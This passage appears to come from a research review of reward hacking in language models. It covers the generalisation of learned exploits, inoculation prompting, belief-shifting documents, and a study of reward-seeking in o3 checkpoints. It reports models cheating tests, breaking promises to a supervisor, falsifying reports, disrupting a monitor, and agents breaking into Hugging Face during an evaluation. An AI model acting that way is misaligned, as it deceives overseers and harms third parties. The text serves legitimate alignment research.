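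The exploits spread to some new tasks, including a chess game in which the models could cheat. The models did less well when they had to search for a loophole, often stopping after the first approach they tried. On the six tests from the Anthropic experiment, misbehaviour stayed close to zero except in Kimi, which sometimes failed a test about disrupting a monitoring system but had also done so before training.

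Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a set of exploits and some inclination to use them, but not a broadly bad character. The same two models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on examples of bad behaviour. Longer training might have changed the result, and nearly all the tasks involved software. Even so, these models learned many exploits that they used on new tasks, and hardly any wider misbehaviour followed. Premise 6 is therefore false as a general rule, though it may hold for some models and ways of training.

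### Inoculation prompting

The best evidence about why misbehaviour spreads comes from *inoculation prompting*, which aims to prevent the spread by telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable. In the Anthropic experiment, telling the model it was allowed to exploit the tests reduced later misbehaviour by 75 to 90 percent, even though the model still exploited the tests more than 99 percent of the time.

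Selection on reward can't explain this difference, because the exploit earned the same reward and took over both with and without the instruction. The instruction changed the context in which the model learned the exploit, making it a way of doing what the developers asked. Without the instruction, exploiting the tests is cheating, which appears alongside other kinds of dishonesty in much of the text that models learn from. Reinforcing the exploit may also strengthen those associations.

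Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, confirmed the effect in a different model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, using instructions that described the exploits. The model learned to exploit nearly every problem and became more misaligned on a combination of other evaluations. When the instructions also included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the model still learned the exploits, but its misalignment stayed about as low as in models that had never learned them.

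They then tried to do the same by changing the model's beliefs before training. They trained it on about 56,000 documents they had written, which described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. Afterwards the model described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged, and judged its own exploits less negatively than before. If misbehaviour spreads because a model regards exploits as wrong, this change in beliefs should have protected it against wider misbehaviour.

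After reinforcement learning without the extra instruction, every run with models trained on the documents scored higher for misalignment (0.37 to 0.55) than every run with models that hadn't read them (0.25 to 0.36). Some of the increase came from the documents themselves, which had already raised misbehaviour on one test before reinforcement learning began.

A second set of documents did work as intended. It linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its results. A model trained on these documents and then on the exploits gave consequentialist reasons for its moral judgements much more often. Training on the exploits alone did not have this effect. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but are too weak to remove an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. Their test used one model and relatively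 few documents, so a larger effort might succeed. The test does show that a model's stated opinion of an exploit does not reliably predict what else it will learn from using it.

Another explanation is that inoculation prompting ties the bad behaviour to the instruction instead of changing what that behaviour is associated with. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, under an instruction describing a model that does so. When they asked it unrelated questions under the same instruction, it gave misaligned answers 21.6 percent of the time if it had trained on another model's wrong answers, and 11.6 percent if it had trained on its own. For the model trained on its own wrong answers, instructions that were only similar, or that asked for right answers, caused no misalignment.

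The results were worse in other cases, such as when the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model later misbehaved under harmless instructions too, including an instruction to be truth-seeking. These experiments used imitation instead of reinforcement learning. Training a model on its own answers is closer to reinforcement learning, so the lower figure of 11.6 percent is probably the better guide to reinforcement learning, though still well above zero.

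Results in reinforcement learning also vary. Golechha and colleagues tried several instructions on one Olmo model and found that, on two tests, misbehaviour was highest when the instructions encouraged exploits, the opposite of Anthropic's result. Replying to a reader, they agreed that low rates and wide margins of error made it hard to conclude much from this. Yudelson and Ivanov tried the reverse of inoculation. They warned a model that had already learned to exploit its reward that doing so was unsafe and completely unacceptable. Exploits briefly became rarer and then returned, while wider misbehaviour barely changed. The model never mentioned the warning, so it may have learned to ignore it.

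Inoculation prompting also has a practical drawback, because a model with permission to exploit a test tends to learn to do so sooner. Developers who use it accept more exploits in training in return for less misbehaviour elsewhere.

### Reward-seeking during capability training

The sabotage experiments test for clearly bad behaviour, so a model with a goal of being rewarded could pass them all if it believed that good behaviour would score well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed about the grader and measured how much their behaviour changed. The researchers were from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI.

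Researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. If the model follows the grader, its style should switch between the copies to match the grader's preference. The documents described both preferences because, if they had described only the grader's, a model might have assumed that users wanted the same thing and adopted the style to please them.

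To check the method, the researchers trained separate models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party. It failed on three of four sets of tasks for the model trained to please users, which appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers think this model had learned its preference poorly.

They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions followed the grader more. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. If training had simply made the model more responsive to documents, it should have affected choices in both kinds of conflict.

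The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty; the other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
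|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

Changing the documents roughly doubled the odds that the early version would break a promise and multiplied the odds for the late version by 68. The late version sometimes wrote that its promise would be a deception, then broke it because it expected the grader to reward the result. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports, the effect of changing the documents also grew from the early version to the late one.

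This is better evidence of reward-seeking than exploits alone, because a habit of using particular loopholes wouldn't depend on beliefs about the grader. It doesn't show whether the model seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. The evidence also comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers had to adjust their documents extensively before the method worked, so a negative result on another model would be hard to interpret. The documents may also have had side effects. In the early version, both sets reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they drew attention to honesty.

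A model that seeks reward could do serious harm if doing so raises its score. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. A METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked rather than stealing the answers.

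Højmark and colleagues also tested whether learning exploits makes a model more reward-seeking, using versions of GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research had trained to exploit coding tests. When the models chose between two ways of building a list in Python, exploit training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in GPT-OSS-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi. The documents never mentioned the exploits, so the training had strengthened something more general than a set of habits, at least in GPT-OSS-120b.

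Yudelson and Ivanov started from the same two models and found little misbehaviour on tests with no obvious reward. Both results would make sense if training on exploits made the models more responsive to graders without making them malicious. Such a model would be dangerous mainly where harm raises its score, so tests that don't reward harm would not reveal the danger.
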